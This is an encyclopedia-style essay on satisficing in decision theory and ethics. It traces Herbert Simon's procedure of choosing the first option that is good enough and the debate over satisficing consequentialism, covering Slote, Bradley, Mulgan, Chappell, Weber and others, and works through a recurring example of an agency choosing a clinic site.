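# Satisficing Consequentialism and the Limits of Computation

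## Satisficing, maximizing and the cost of working things out

Satisficing means choosing an option because it is good enough, even if it may not be the best. An option is good enough if its value is at or above a set threshold, also called an aspiration level. The American social scientist Herbert Simon introduced the idea in 1955 to describe how people and firms choose when they cannot work out which option is best. Economists, psychologists and management scholars have studied it since, and *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) surveys more than sixty years of their work.

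Moral philosophers later adopted the word. Satisficing consequentialism is the view that an act is right if its consequences are good enough, even when better ones were available. Simon's reason for settling was that the best option is hard to find. The moral claim, in its purest form, does not depend on any difficulty or burden, so evidence for one idea may not support the other.

### Consequentialism and expected value

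The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines consequentialism as the view that normative properties, such as the moral rightness of an act, depend only on consequences. Its classic form is the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, who judged acts by the balance of pleasure over pain for everyone affected. Philip Pettit's *Direct Consequentialism Unlimited* describes consequentialism as a generalization of utilitarianism that appeared in the mid-twentieth century and allowed for goods other than happiness.

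A consequentialist theory needs a ranking of outcomes and a rule for judging acts by that ranking. The classic utilitarians used a maximizing rule, on which an act is right only if no available alternative has better consequences. The same ranking can be combined with other rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats maximizing as one of the many claims that make up classic utilitarianism, most pairs of which are logically independent. A philosopher can therefore require only satisfactory consequences, rather than the best, and remain a consequentialist.

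Suppose a health agency has a fixed budget to build and run one clinic, and twenty candidate sites. It cares only about how many patients the clinic will treat over its lifetime. To find out how well a site would serve, the agency has to pay surveyors and analysts from the same budget, so each assessment uses up money that would have treated 200 patients.

Even a careful assessment leaves some uncertainty. A clinic by the river might have a 90% chance of treating 8,000 patients and a 10% chance of treating nobody because a flood destroys it before it opens. People usually summarize such an option by its expected value, the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. For the river clinic this is 0.9 × 8,000 + 0.1 × 0, or 7,200 patients. A clinic on the hill that would certainly treat 7,000 has an expected value of 7,000, so an agency that maximizes expected value builds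 by the river.

Consequentialists disagree about whether the agency acted wrongly if the flood then comes. In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, the philosopher Brad Hooker distinguishes actual-consequence consequentialism, on which the answer depends on what happened, from expected-value consequentialism, on which the agency chose rightly and was unlucky.

### What makes an act right, and how to choose one

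A criterion of rightness is an account of what makes an act right, while a decision procedure is a method for choosing what to do. People can easily confuse the two, because the most obvious way to follow a criterion is to apply it directly. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, Hooker describes the simplest version of act-consequentialism, which judges each act by its own consequences, as using the criterion as the decision procedure. The agent accepts the criterion, works out the expected value of each alternative before acting, and picks the act with the highest expected value.

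Calculation takes time and money, though, and people get it wrong. An agency that accepted a strictly maximizing criterion might treat more patients by following a rule of thumb than by trying to calculate the best site every time, and then the rule of thumb would be the better procedure by the agency's own criterion. Hooker argues that consequentialists should in general prescribe a decision procedure dominated by rules. He also thinks it can be problematic to do so while denying rules any part in the criterion, so separating the criterion from the procedure is less straightforward than it may look. The distinction is still indispensable here, because satisficing can be part of either the criterion or the procedure, and Simon made it part of the procedure.

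### Simon's procedure

In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon traced his interest in the matter to a dispute over a playground budget. In 1934–5 he was studying public recreation in Milwaukee, which the school board and the public works department ran together. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree about the aims of the programme, but they kept quarrelling over how to divide the money between maintaining the grounds and supervising the children's play. According to his economics textbooks, they should have moved money from one use to the other until the last dollar did equal good in both. They did not do this because they could not work out where that point was. Nobody could measure how the good done depended on the money spent, and each manager had his own idea of what a playground was for.

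Twenty years later Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), described what a chooser needs in order to follow the textbook answer. The "economic man" of traditional theory has clear and extensive knowledge of his circumstances, stable preferences, and the skill to compute which course of action ranks highest. He must be able to attach a definite payoff to every possible outcome, so no consequence can be unanticipated, and to say of any two outcomes which is better or that they are equal. To maximize expected value, he also needs a probability for each outcome. Simon found no evidence that people do, or could, perform these computations in real choices of any complexity.

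He had in mind limits of both information and calculation, and he thought any sensible account of rationality must take the limits of calculation as given. He counted the brain's capacity to compute among the constraints on choice, just as an animal's top speed limits what it can do, even though this capacity lies "within the skin" of the chooser.

A maximizer lists every option, evaluates them all, and takes the best. Simon proposed instead that the agent satisfice, which means setting an aspiration level, examining the options one at a time, and taking the first that reaches it. His example was a house seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable and has to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. Simon also used chess to show how much work satisficing could save. Sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking for a clearly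 good line of play instead of the best one, Simon cut the number he had to examine in two test positions to fewer than 100.

Suppose that, before assessing a site for the clinic, the agency regards every figure from 0 to 10,000 patients as equally likely, whatever it has learned about the other sites. The fees for assessing all twenty sites could otherwise pay for treating 4,000 patients. The best of the twenty will on average treat about 9,500, which leaves a net figure of about 5,500. If the agency instead accepts the first site that reaches a threshold of 7,000, it will on average assess between three and four sites, with fees equivalent to treating about 670 patients. The site it accepts will on average treat 8,500, which leaves roughly 7,800. If the assessments were free, assessing every site would be better, since the best site would on average treat about 1,000 more patients than the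 first acceptable one.

So an agency that wants only to treat as many patients as possible has reason to satisfice when searching for a better option is expensive. It doesn't have to believe that treating 7,000 patients is morally enough.

Simon's satisficer still prefers better options to good ones. In the appendix to the 1955 paper, the house seller sets an acceptance price each day and, if several offers exceed it, takes the highest. The threshold determines when to stop looking, and the chooser then takes the best option available. Simon (1996) later wrote in *The Sciences of the Artificial* that a satisficer accepts good enough alternatives "not because less is preferred to more but because there is no choice."

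The verb "satisfice" came a year after the model, in a 1956 sequel that focused on the environment instead of the chooser. Simon asked how simple a set of choice mechanisms could be and still reproduce the broad features of adaptive behaviour. He answered that the environments to which organisms must adapt have properties that allow simpler ways of choosing, and that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not, in general, optimize. *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024) dates the better-known label for the whole approach, "bounded rationality", to 1957.

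Simon also came to think that there was more than one way to settle for less than the true optimum. An agency could reduce every site to a distance and a land price and compute the best site on those two figures. Or it could send surveyors to a handful of sites to look at flood risk, bus routes and local illness, and take one that seemed good. The first method finds an optimum for a simplified world, while the second finds a satisfactory answer for a more realistic one. Simon counted both as satisficing and held that neither is better in general.

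### How the aspiration level moves

A fixed threshold can be so high that no option reaches it and the search never ends, or so low that nearly everything passes and the choice depends on which option came up first. Simon addressed both problems with an aspiration level that rises when a chooser finds satisfactory options easily and falls when they are hard to find. He called this a "vague principle" and left its exact form open. The adjustment leaves fewer acceptable options where good ones are plentiful and makes some option acceptable where they are scarce. An agency that has assessed six sites without finding one above 5,000 patients will lower its threshold, and if its first three sites all exceed 8,000 it may raise the threshold for the next clinic.

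The chooser can also respond to a poor run by widening the search without changing the standard. The agency might consider sites outside the town before it accepts a worse clinic. Simon treated an organism as more persistent the more it adjusts the range of options it considers and the less it adjusts its aspirations.

The aspiration level may also have several parts. In Simon's later account, a person has separate aspirations for things like pleasant work, love and good food, and an option satisfices only if it meets all of them. If no option does, the person keeps searching while one or more of the aspirations gradually falls. The chooser therefore doesn't have to say how much of one good is worth how much of another, which the two managers in Milwaukee could not do.

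The appendix on house-selling gives an exact answer, for one special case, to the question of where the level should start and how fast it should move. It is an early solution to what mathematicians now call an optimal stopping problem. A seller who knows the probabilities of all future offers can calculate the acceptance price that maximizes the expected sale price. Simon suggested that a seller without such nearly complete information starts with a rather high price, watches the offers that come in, and adjusts the price until an offer is acceptable, without calculating any probabilities. He later allowed that, in the long run, adaptive aspirations of this kind might be equivalent to optimal choice once search costs are counted, but he attached more weight to the fact that people can carry the procedure out.

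### One word, two claims

Satisficing is instrumental when an agent adopts it because it expects to do best overall that way, given the time and resources that search and computation take. The agency that stops at the first site above 7,000 patients satisfices instrumentally, as does Simon's house seller. Satisficing is non-instrumental when someone holds it to be permissible in itself, even if doing better would require no extra effort or sacrifice. The satisficing consequentialism that the philosopher Michael Slote defended in the 1980s is non-instrumental.

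Suppose the agency has finished its search, having assessed two sites and paid the fees. The first would treat 7,200 patients and the second 9,000, and building costs the same on either. The director knows all this and chooses the first, reasoning that 7,200 is enough. This is submaximizing, which means knowingly choosing a worse option when a better one is available. Simon's procedure doesn't support this choice, since he expected a chooser to take the best of the options it knows. If the director acted permissibly, the reason has to come from morality or from some other account of what reason allows, not from the cost of surveys, which the agency has already paid.

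A defence of a good-enough choice may rest on either claim, and each needs a different kind of support. The instrumental claim depends on whether the likely gains from further deliberation justify the effort, and a better procedure would refute it. The other claim depends on arguments about what morality may demand of people.

Satisficers must also explain who sets the threshold and on what basis. The clinic example gave no reason for choosing 7,000 patients. A defender of instrumental satisficing can try to derive the figure from the resources another assessment would use and the chance of finding something better, but Simon insisted that the chooser does not generally know these quantities. Someone who thinks morality requires only a good enough outcome cannot appeal to the resources saved by ending the search, and has to explain why the threshold is 7,000 patients rather than 6,000 or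 9,000.

If people satisfice because they cannot calculate enough, an agent that can calculate far more may have less reason to. In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon granted that no question of computational efficiency would arise for an omniscient being. He thought computers had enlarged the range of problems people could solve outright by only "a little bit". Two years later he expected decision theory's advice to change as computers grew more powerful. How far it should change depends on what work a decision requires. A faster computer speeds up the analysts' work on the twenty sites, but someone may still have to go out and test the ground.

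## Good enough as a basic moral standard

Michael Slote set out satisficing consequentialism in a 1984 paper of that name, mostly through examples that don't involve the limits that concerned Simon.

Slote began with choices that people make for themselves. In his example, an office worker has had a good lunch and by mid-afternoon is neither hungry nor quite full. She would enjoy a chocolate bar or a soft drink, and both are free and within reach, but she takes neither because she is content as she is. She isn't dieting, busy or worried about spoiling her dinner. Slote thinks her choice is perfectly rational. The effort of searching can't explain it, because she already knows that the snack is there and that she would enjoy it. She isn't avoiding a sacrifice either, since she would give up nothing by taking it. Hurka, in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, finds the case persuasive and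 asks why someone who is already reasonably content must make herself more so.

Slote also had his own version of the house seller. As *Supererogation and Consequentialism* describes it, the seller sets an acceptable price based on what she paid, what her next house will cost and what similar houses fetch. She may then take the first offer that reaches that price, even if she knows she could get more. Simon's seller would have held out for the higher price if she had known she could get it.

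Slote then turned to choices that affect other people. A poor family's car breaks down outside a resort hotel, and the manager offers them a free cabin, believing it would be wrong not to. She goes down the list of empty cabins and gives them the first one that is large enough and in good repair, although a better one is also empty. Slote thinks she has acted rightly. This is the weakest of his cases, because reading the rest of the list would take a little time, so Simon could explain why she stopped. The case supports Slote's claim only if she would still have acted rightly had she been able to see the whole list at a glance and had the better cabin been no more trouble to anyone.

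In Slote's example of the warrior's wish, a warrior has died in a good cause, and the gods grant him one wish for those he leaves behind. He asks that his family be comfortably well off, knowing that he could have asked for something better. A larger wish would take no longer to make and would require no sacrifice from him, since he is about to enter Paradise, where he will no longer care about his former life. Slote thinks common sense would not accuse him of wronging his family or lacking benevolence.

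The argument is that if reason allows a person to settle for enough on her own behalf, benevolence may, by analogy, allow her to settle for enough on behalf of others. Pettit rejected the premise about reason, replying that "good enough" does not justify taking the worse of two known options. The analogy is also questionable, because the office worker gives up only her own pleasure, whereas the warrior's family could ask him why he stopped where he did. A satisficer can drop the claim about rationality and keep the moral one, but *Supererogation and Consequentialism* points out that the moral claim then has no clear rationale beyond its fit with the judgements it was meant to explain.

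### What the view was meant to gain

Maximizing consequentialism implies that many ordinary activities are wrong if the time or money they take could do more good elsewhere. Slater's examples in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* are going to the cinema, buying a spare pair of shoes and having a drink at the pub. Many people reject the theory for this reason, which philosophers call the demandingness objection. Slote hoped that a good-enough standard would answer the objection and bring consequentialism closer to common sense.

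He also wanted to make room for supererogatory acts, which go beyond the call of duty. The usual example comes from the philosopher J. O. Urmson, who in 1958 described a soldier throwing himself on a live grenade to save his comrades. A supererogatory act is optional and morally better than something else the agent could permissibly have done. Maximizing consequentialism can make an act optional when two acts tie for best, but it can't make one permissible act better than another. If morality requires only what is good enough, any act that does more than that is both optional and better.

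The warrior's wish fits these aims less well than it seems to, because the demandingness objection is about burdens and a larger wish would not have burdened the warrior. A person could agree that morality shouldn't forbid a drink at the pub and still think the warrior should have asked for more. Most later defenders of satisficing have taken roughly that position.

### Where to put the threshold

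Hurka distinguishes two possible meanings of "good enough". On an absolute threshold, an outcome is good enough if it reaches a fixed level of goodness. On a comparative threshold, it is good enough if it comes reasonably close to the best the agent could bring about. The two agree when things are going badly and the agent can raise them at most a little above the fixed level, since neither then requires the best. If she cannot raise things to that level, the absolute threshold requires her to do all she can, while the comparative one requires only a reasonable share of the possible improvement. If things are already above the level, the absolute threshold requires nothing of her, but the comparative one still requires that share.

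In 2006 the philosopher Ben Bradley stated several versions of satisficing consequentialism precisely enough to test. U is the utility, or total value, of an act's outcome. In each version, n is a fixed number, and an act is right if and only if it meets that version's condition.

- **Absolute level satisficing consequentialism (ALSC):** U(act) ≥ n, or no alternative has higher utility.
- **Comparative satisficing consequentialism 1 (CSC1):** U(act) ÷ U(best alternative) ≥ n, where n is between 0 and 1.
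- **Comparative satisficing consequentialism 2 (CSC2):** U(act) + n ≥ U(best alternative), where n is greater than 0.

Suppose the health agency has finished its search and knows how many patients a clinic would treat at each of five sites. It takes the number for each site as the utility of building there.

| Patients treated | ALSC (n = 7,000) | CSC1 (n = 0.9) | CSC2 (n = 3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
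| 9,000 | right | right | right |
| 8,200 | right | right | right |
| 7,200 | right | wrong | right |
| 6,500 | wrong | wrong | right |
| 5,000 | wrong | wrong | wrong |

In a smaller town where the best site would treat only 3,000 people, the same numbers give very different results. ALSC requires the agency to choose the best site, because none reaches 7,000. CSC1 allows any site that would treat at least 2,700. CSC2 allows a clinic that treats nobody, since 0 + 3,000 equals the best available figure. CSC1 also works only when utilities are positive. If the best available outcome is worth −10 and another is worth −50, dividing the second by the first gives 5, so the much worse act passes.

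Hurka thinks the right kind of threshold depends on what is valuable. If the good is pleasure or contentment, he finds an absolute threshold attractive and a comparative one unacceptable, because a comparative threshold would let someone relieve only a reasonable percentage of a person's intense pain when they could relieve all of it without any sacrifice. If the good includes achievement, he thinks the absolute threshold fails too. A Bach or an Einstein could reach any ordinary level with a small effort, and it seems wrong to say that his duty to develop his talents ends there. Hurka prefers maximizing for achievement. He presents these conclusions as the balance of intuitive judgement, and they don't specify how high a threshold should be.

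### Preventing good for no reason

Bradley's main objection applies wherever the threshold lies. Suppose the threshold is 20. If a person stays on the couch, events will produce 100 units of value, but if she gets up and interferes, they will produce 20. She has nothing to gain from interfering, yet ALSC implies that getting up to destroy 80 units of value is right, because the remaining 20 meet the threshold.

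Bradley calls this the gratuitous prevention of goodness. The comparative versions limit it but still permit some. With n at 0.9, CSC1 lets her get up to lower the total from 100 to 90, and with n at 20, CSC2 lets her lower it to 80.

A satisficer might reply that failing to produce extra good is different from stepping in to stop it. Many people think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so perhaps an agent may leave good undone but may not get up and prevent it. But the three formulas use only the utilities of the available acts. If one act yields 100 and the other yields 20, it makes no difference which one is staying put and which is getting up. To distinguish the two cases, the satisficer would have to make rightness depend partly on how an agent brings about an outcome, which would give up the consequentialist part of the theory.

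The distinction wouldn't remove all the counterexamples anyway. *Supererogation and Consequentialism* quotes a case by the philosopher Tim Mulgan in which Achilles is in a locked room with a keypad and a screen showing how many people live below the poverty line. If he types any number up to that total, that many people will escape poverty, the door will open, and he will lose nothing. He types a fairly large number, well short of the total, and explains that it is good enough. His choice looks indefensible, even though he has harmed nobody, prevented nothing and, like the warrior, merely asked for less than he could have had.

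One difference is that the warrior's family ends up comfortable, while the people Achilles leaves out remain poor. Setting a threshold for each person's condition, instead of for the total, would explain why the two cases seem so different. But it would still permit someone to spoil other people's good fortune for no reason, as long as those people stayed above the threshold.

Mulgan's best-known case involves killing. A trolley carrying ten people is heading for a cliff, and Mary is on a bridge above the line with a heavy sandbag, a light sandbag and a bystander named Bob. Turri, in *You Can't Get Away With Murder That Easily*, sets out her options, none of which costs her anything:

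- If she throws the heavy sandbag, everyone lives.
- If she throws the light sandbag, two passengers fall out and die.
- If she throws Bob, he and one passenger die.
- If she shoots Bob, his body stops the trolley and only he dies.

Suppose a satisficer says that throwing the light sandbag is good enough. Two people die if Mary throws it, and only one dies if she shoots Bob. Any outcome at least as good as a good enough outcome must also be good enough, so Mary may shoot Bob or, by the same reasoning, throw him off the bridge.

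The satisficer could raise the threshold until using the heavy sandbag is the only permissible option. But Mulgan argues in *How Satisficers Get Away with Murder* that a theory lenient enough to avoid unreasonable demands has to permit Mary to kill. For example, a threshold that requires only nine-tenths of the possible good in everyday life also permits her to kill Bob to save ten passengers.

Maximizing consequentialists also have to permit some killings, such as killing a patient whose organs would save five others. Slater points out that they can at least say the killing has the best consequences, and can argue that intuition misleads people because murders usually have terrible ones. The satisficer can't say this about Bob, because Mary had an option that killed nobody and that the satisficer herself ranks as better.

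A utility threshold has another weakness, which Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, considers more basic. The value of an outcome is a poor guide to how hard it is to bring about. A low threshold excuses people from doing enormous good at almost no trouble, and a high one can require a terrible sacrifice for a slight improvement. So even apart from murder, limiting how much good people must do doesn't reliably limit their burden.

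### Letting the agent's sacrifice set the standard

Turri answered Mulgan by adding a condition. An outcome is good enough only if it is at least as good as any the agent could achieve "without sacrificing something of appreciable personal importance to her." None of Mary's options requires her to sacrifice anything, so only the heavy sandbag is good enough. Turri does not think it too demanding to require an agent to do better when this involves no personal sacrifice.

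The condition also requires the warrior to make the best wish he can, since he gives up nothing by making it. Turri keeps the limit on what morality demands but drops the claim that people may settle for less when they could do better without giving anything up. Slote's cases were meant to support that claim.

Turri anticipated a harder version of Mary's choice. If throwing the heavy sandbag would paralyse her because of an old spinal injury, his condition no longer requires her to throw it. But meeting the condition is necessary, not sufficient, for an outcome to be good enough, so the theory doesn't settle whether she may shoot Bob. Turri left "appreciable personal importance" undefined and ended by saying that it would be nice to have a sufficient condition as well.

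Bradley considered a version in which an agent may settle for a good enough outcome only when every better option would leave her worse off. This rules out preventing good for no reason, but it lets her destroy a large benefit to others to keep a tiny one for herself, provided the total stays above the threshold. Rogers's *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism* (2010) calls such acts inappropriate preventions of goodness, because the agent has a reason for them but not a sufficient one. Rogers proposes that an agent may do less than the best only if doing the best would make her worse off to a "comparatively significant" degree.

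A second version of Rogers's view also takes into account how good things were before the act and how much effort a better option would take. In his example, Trent is relaxing on a bench and would slightly enjoy a candy bar from a nearby stand. Rogers thinks Trent may stay on the bench, because the extra pleasure is small compared with the trouble of getting the candy bar. The case resembles Slote's afternoon snack, but Rogers's explanation relies on the trouble of getting up, whereas Slote had put the snack within reach.

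Mulgan replied to Turri that views of this sort aren't really consequentialist, because they define obligations partly by how much the agent must sacrifice. The reply has some force, since an impartial ranking of outcomes counts a loss of welfare equally whoever suffers it, while these rules give special importance to the agent's own losses. Rogers says that judgements about how large a sacrifice has to be will be largely intuitive, and that he has no precise algorithm for making them.

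### A limit on willpower

Chappell's *Willpower Satisficing* moved the threshold from outcomes to effort. Morality can require up to some amount of willpower, X, of an agent in her situation. An act is permissible if it does at least as much good as any alternative that takes no more willpower than X or the act itself, whichever is greater.

Suppose X is 10 units of willpower. One act takes 3 units and does 50 units of good, and another takes 10 and does 80. Two more take 25 each and do 90 and 200 units of good. The agent may do 80 units of good at an effort of 10, or 200 at an effort of 25. She may not do 50, because she could do 80 without exceeding X. She may not do 90, though that is more than the minimum of 80, because the same effort would do 200.

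On Chappell's view, it is wrong to get off the couch to destroy 80 units of value, since staying put takes less effort and has a better result. Mary has to throw the heavy sandbag if doing so is no harder than her other options. Chappell thinks holding back is often easier than acting, and that this may explain whatever importance the distinction between doing and allowing harm has. He doesn't assume that doing harm is worse in itself.

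He measures burdens by willpower instead of lost welfare because he thinks an act's demand on willpower can differ from its effect on welfare. A person who has never considered giving away a large part of her savings would find it hard to start. If she had set up the same donation while sleepwalking, and had got used to the idea in her dreams, she might find it fairly easy to let the payment go through, although she would lose just as much money. Regular exercise can also take a good deal of willpower while making a person better off.

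This has an awkward consequence for people who find sacrifice easy. Chappell imagines Adam, who has taken a pill that temporarily suppresses his emotions. Adam can save either five strangers or his best friend, and he knows that if he saves the strangers, he will grieve for the rest of his life once the pill wears off. If impartial morality favours saving the five, Chappell accepts that Adam must do it, because the choice takes no great effort at that moment.

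Chappell explains more fully than Turri or Rogers where the threshold comes from. He borrows a theory on which people deserve blame when they act with too little concern for others. The threshold, X, is the effort a particular person needs to make at a particular time to act with adequate concern. A selfish person has to make a large effort to treat others decently, so his X is high. If he becomes kinder and needs only a quarter of the effort, X falls by the same proportion. Someone who maliciously wants to spoil things for others has to make whatever effort it takes to overcome that desire.

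The account still needs a line between adequate and inadequate concern, and Chappell assumes that a theory of blame can supply it. He argues that there is a sharp natural difference between blaming someone slightly and not blaming her at all, and that no similar difference separates "good enough" acts from others. This gives some reason to think that a line exists, but it doesn't show where the line is. Chappell also allows judgements about the right value of X to influence the theory of blame. His claim about permissibility is more modest than Slote's. He thinks maximizing consequentialism correctly describes what people have most reason to do, and he uses satisficing only to say when they are blameworthy for doing less.

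Slater has argued that this theory is too lenient in some cases and too strict about people who do more than the minimum. Suppose a man takes his mother out to dinner when he could permissibly have stayed at home, and he chooses his own favourite restaurant over hers. If hers would have taken no more effort and produced slightly more happiness, the theory implies that he acted wrongly. Slater accepts that a defender could call this a minor wrong that deserves no criticism.

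His other objection is more serious. He adapts a case from the philosopher Joe Horton, in which two children are about to be crushed by a collapsing building. A bystander can do nothing, save one child and have his arms crushed, or save both and suffer the same injury. He is permitted to do nothing, because the sacrifice is so great, but it seems plainly wrong to give up his arms and save only one child. Chappell's rule also forbids saving only one, since saving both takes no more effort.

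Slater then makes saving both children slightly harder, because the bystander would catch the second child's cold. Each option is now the best available at its own level of effort, so the rule permits saving only one. By the same reasoning, the rule can permit murder if killing someone is slightly easier than a much better alternative and doing nothing is also permissible. Chappell himself says that an agent may never do a little good when slightly more effort would do a huge amount, and he suggests varying X with the situation to prevent this. But if the bystander would deserve no blame for doing nothing, X can't be high enough to require him to save both.

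Slater considers whether comparing options of roughly equal effort would help. Suppose gifts of £50 to £99 feel about equally hard to make and £100 feels harder. A gift of £50 saves one child, each further pound up to £99 adds a small comfort, and £100 saves a second child. The rule forbids giving £50, because £99 does slightly more good for about the same effort, but it permits giving £99 even though one more pound would save another life. If the donor has to make the comparison again after each increase, she can end up giving away almost everything in small steps.

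He also tries forbidding an act only when a similar effort would do "significantly" more good. If that means a significant proportion, Bob's life may not count as significant when there are a thousand people on the trolley. If any life counts as significant, a donor may have to keep giving as long as a few more dollars would save someone, while a person who does only the minimum isn't required to do more.

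### A ratio of good to burden

Weber thinks any fixed limit on burdens causes these difficulties. Such a limit can demand too much even when the burden is small. In one of his examples, he has a spare bouquet that would give his elderly neighbour a little pleasure, but the weather is bad and his chair is comfortable. Taking the flowers round is well within any plausible limit, so Chappell's rule requires it, but Weber finds it excessive to blame someone for staying in.

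Limiting the burdens morality can impose may also make it demand too little. Weber imagines being stuck on a railway track as an express train approaches. He can save himself only by blowing up the train and killing most of its passengers. Letting the train hit him is as heavy a burden as there could be, but he thinks morality requires it.

His proposal is to compare the extra good an alternative would do with the extra burden it would impose. For a better but more burdensome act *a* and a less burdensome act *b*, the ratio is

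(goodness of *a* − goodness of *b*) ÷ (burden of *a* − burden of *b*).

An act is impermissible if some alternative does more good for the same burden or less, or if some more burdensome alternative does enough extra good per extra unit of burden. The flowers do too little good to justify even a small burden, while the lives on the train justify a very large one.

Slater's illustrative figures show how this deals with the collapsing building. An agent can do nothing, spend five points of effort to produce 10 units of good, or spend slightly more, say six points, to produce 10,000. Choosing the best option over the middle one adds 9,990 units for one more point of effort. Choosing it over doing nothing adds 10,000 units for six points, or about 1,667 per point. If the threshold is 5,000 units per point, the agent may do nothing or choose the best option, but may not choose the middle one.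 This matches most people's judgement about the two children. But with a threshold of 1,000, doing nothing would also be wrong.

A constant ratio can still lead to very large demands. Suppose you are obliged to donate €50 to save a life. If each further €50 saves another life and is the same burden to you, you are obliged to donate that too. The philosopher Ulla Wessels has suggested giving agents a bulk discount, so that the good required for each extra unit of burden rises as their burdens grow. Weber thinks this is unnecessary, because losing €50 hurts more after a person has given away €1,000, and the ratio already reflects this. He accepts that there is no absolute limit on what morality can require.

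Slater had considered a ratio of this kind, alongside a limit on effort, and found it promising, but he rejected it because of agents with unusual motives. Suppose a woman would lose her legs if she reached either the sandbag or the gun, so she is permitted to do nothing. Suppose also that she hates Bob so much that going to the sandbag rather than the gun takes an enormous effort of will. The extra effort lowers the ratio, and if the effort is great enough, she is permitted to shoot him.

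Weber's version drops the limit on effort, but his formula also leaves out why an act is burdensome, so it appears to have the same problem if burdens are measured by willpower. Measuring them by the effort a typical person would need would exclude the woman's hatred, but also the difficulties of people who find an act unusually hard for innocent reasons.

The ratio has the same structure as an earlier proposal by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who would let each person give her own interests a certain amount of extra weight. Scheffler justifies the threshold by the independent importance of a person's own point of view. Weber wants his view to be compatible with an impartial ranking of outcomes, so he relies instead on intuitions about when a demand is excessive. He does not propose a value for the ratio, and says choosing one would take careful comparison of cases and a fuller account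 of what burdens are.

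## Telling the two kinds of satisficing apart

Pettit replied to Slote in the same 1984 symposium. He argued that a consequentialist can have good reason to prescribe satisficing (Thesis A), but that satisficing without such a reason is irrational (Thesis B). He objected only to Slote's claim that people who settle for good enough need no further justification.

In *Two Views of Satisficing*, Slote (2004) later named the two positions "instrumental" and "non-instrumental" and called his own "decidedly the minority view." They are hard to tell apart in ordinary life because both kinds of satisficer often make the same choice.

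### Pettit's three satisficers

Pettit distinguished three people who settle for less than the best. One does so to save computation, which is Simon's reason. She takes the first option that reaches her threshold, and since every earlier option fell short, it is also the best she has evaluated. If two acceptable options come up together, she takes the better one, as Simon's house seller does.

Another has what Pettit called Solon's reason, after the Athenian lawgiver. She settles to cultivate moderation, which she expects to give her a better life. *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* (Slote 1985) points out that the Epicureans likewise recommended modest desires as a means to a more pleasant life overall. *Rationality within Reason* (Schmidtz 1992) gives a more practical version of the argument. Someone who moves whenever a better house comes up for sale never stays long enough to recover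 the costs of moving. To benefit from a house, she has to stop looking for a while and be content with it. A person with this habit will sometimes turn down an option she knows to be better, since she would hardly be content if she took every improvement.

The last of Pettit's satisficers takes the worse of two options she has already evaluated, and her only reason is that it is good enough. Pettit objects that this gives her a reason to take it, but no reason to take it over the better one.

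Of the three, only the person with Simon's reason always takes the best option she has evaluated. So if someone turns down a better option she has already evaluated, an observer can rule out Simon's reason but can't tell from the refusal alone whether she has Solon's reason or none.

### A dilemma about selling a house

Tenenbaum, in *Acting and satisficing*, presents the choice between the two views as a dilemma. He formulates two rules, which in slightly simplified form are:

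- **General satisficing rule:** in any choice, there is some level of value such that a person may take any option at or above it, simply because the option reaches that level, even if a better one is available.
- **Restricted satisficing rule:** in some choices, features of the situation allow a person to take any option at or above a certain level, even if a better one is available.

A woman selling her house may accept an offer of $150,000 because it is good enough, even if she thinks she could probably get more by holding out. But if a buyer gave her a choice between $150,000 and $160,000, it would be obviously irrational to take the lower offer, other things being equal.

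The general rule can't explain the difference, because $150,000 is equally good in both cases. The restricted rule can, because holding out means prolonged anxiety and unsettled plans, while taking the higher of two written offers does not. But a maximizer can give the same explanation. The seller wants peace of mind as well as money, and she gets the best combination of the two by selling now. So a defender of satisficing has to choose between the general rule, which permits something absurd, and the restricted rule, which maximizers already accept.

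Tenenbaum makes the same point with ice cream. If two tubs cost the same and are equally fattening, it is hard to see why anyone should take the worse one just because it is good enough. But if a shopper has already bought the worse one and is leaving the shop when a delivery of the better kind arrives, she may reasonably keep it, even though the shop offers easy refunds.

Schmidtz explains such cases by distinguishing local from global goals. Finding a house is a local goal, because it concerns one part of a person's life. Her global goal is for her life as a whole to go as well as possible. Looking at houses takes time from her children, work and health, so satisficing locally may be the best way to pursue the global goal. She can limit the search by looking for a month and taking the best house she has found, which is local optimizing under a constraint. She can also limit it by taking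 the first satisfactory house, which is satisficing. If she finds one in the first five minutes, she may take it, or decide that she was too pessimistic and raise her standard.

A satisficer doesn't have to calculate that stopping at a satisfactory option is best. Schmidtz insists that she stops because the option is satisfactory, and that calling her a subtle kind of optimizer credits her with calculations that people often don't perform and couldn't perform with the information they have. Her broader goal explains why it makes sense for her to have a rule of stopping there.

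Schmidtz thinks the explanation fails when both options are already available. If a seller receives satisfactory offers of $200,000 and $210,000 at the same time and prefers the larger, she can't justify taking the smaller by saying that it is satisfactory, because the larger is satisfactory too. He concludes that satisficing can have only instrumental value. A person who satisfices gives up the chance of something preferable and needs a reason for doing so.

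One might object that the maximizer's account leaves the seller too little freedom. Intuitively, she could sell for $150,000 or hold out for a bit more without making a mistake either way. A maximizer seems to have to say that one of these options is best, or that by an unlikely coincidence they are exactly equal. Tenenbaum gives the maximizer two replies. The best available rule of thumb may be too coarse to distinguish between the options, in which case she may choose either. Her preferences may also be too imprecise to determine exactly how much money a week of uncertainty is worth. He nevertheless believes that some rational satisficing rules are valid whether or not they help anyone maximize, and he defends them with a different argument, about long-term projects.

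### Making the better option known and free

These arguments suggest a test for any claim that a person may settle for good enough. The test is whether she may still decline a better option when she knows about it and can have it without extra effort or sacrifice. If she may not, the permission to settle was instrumental; otherwise it has some other basis.

Suppose the health agency has found a site where a clinic would treat 8,200 patients, and assessing another would use up money that could treat 200. The next site has an 18% chance of being better, and if it is, a clinic there would treat 900 more patients on average. The expected gain is 0.18 × 900, or 162 patients, which is less than 200, so the agency should stop. Now suppose a landowner sends in a reliable survey, done at her own expense, showing that a clinic on her land would treat 9,000 patients and cost no more to build. The agency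 no longer has any instrumental reason to settle for 8,200, and it should build on her land.

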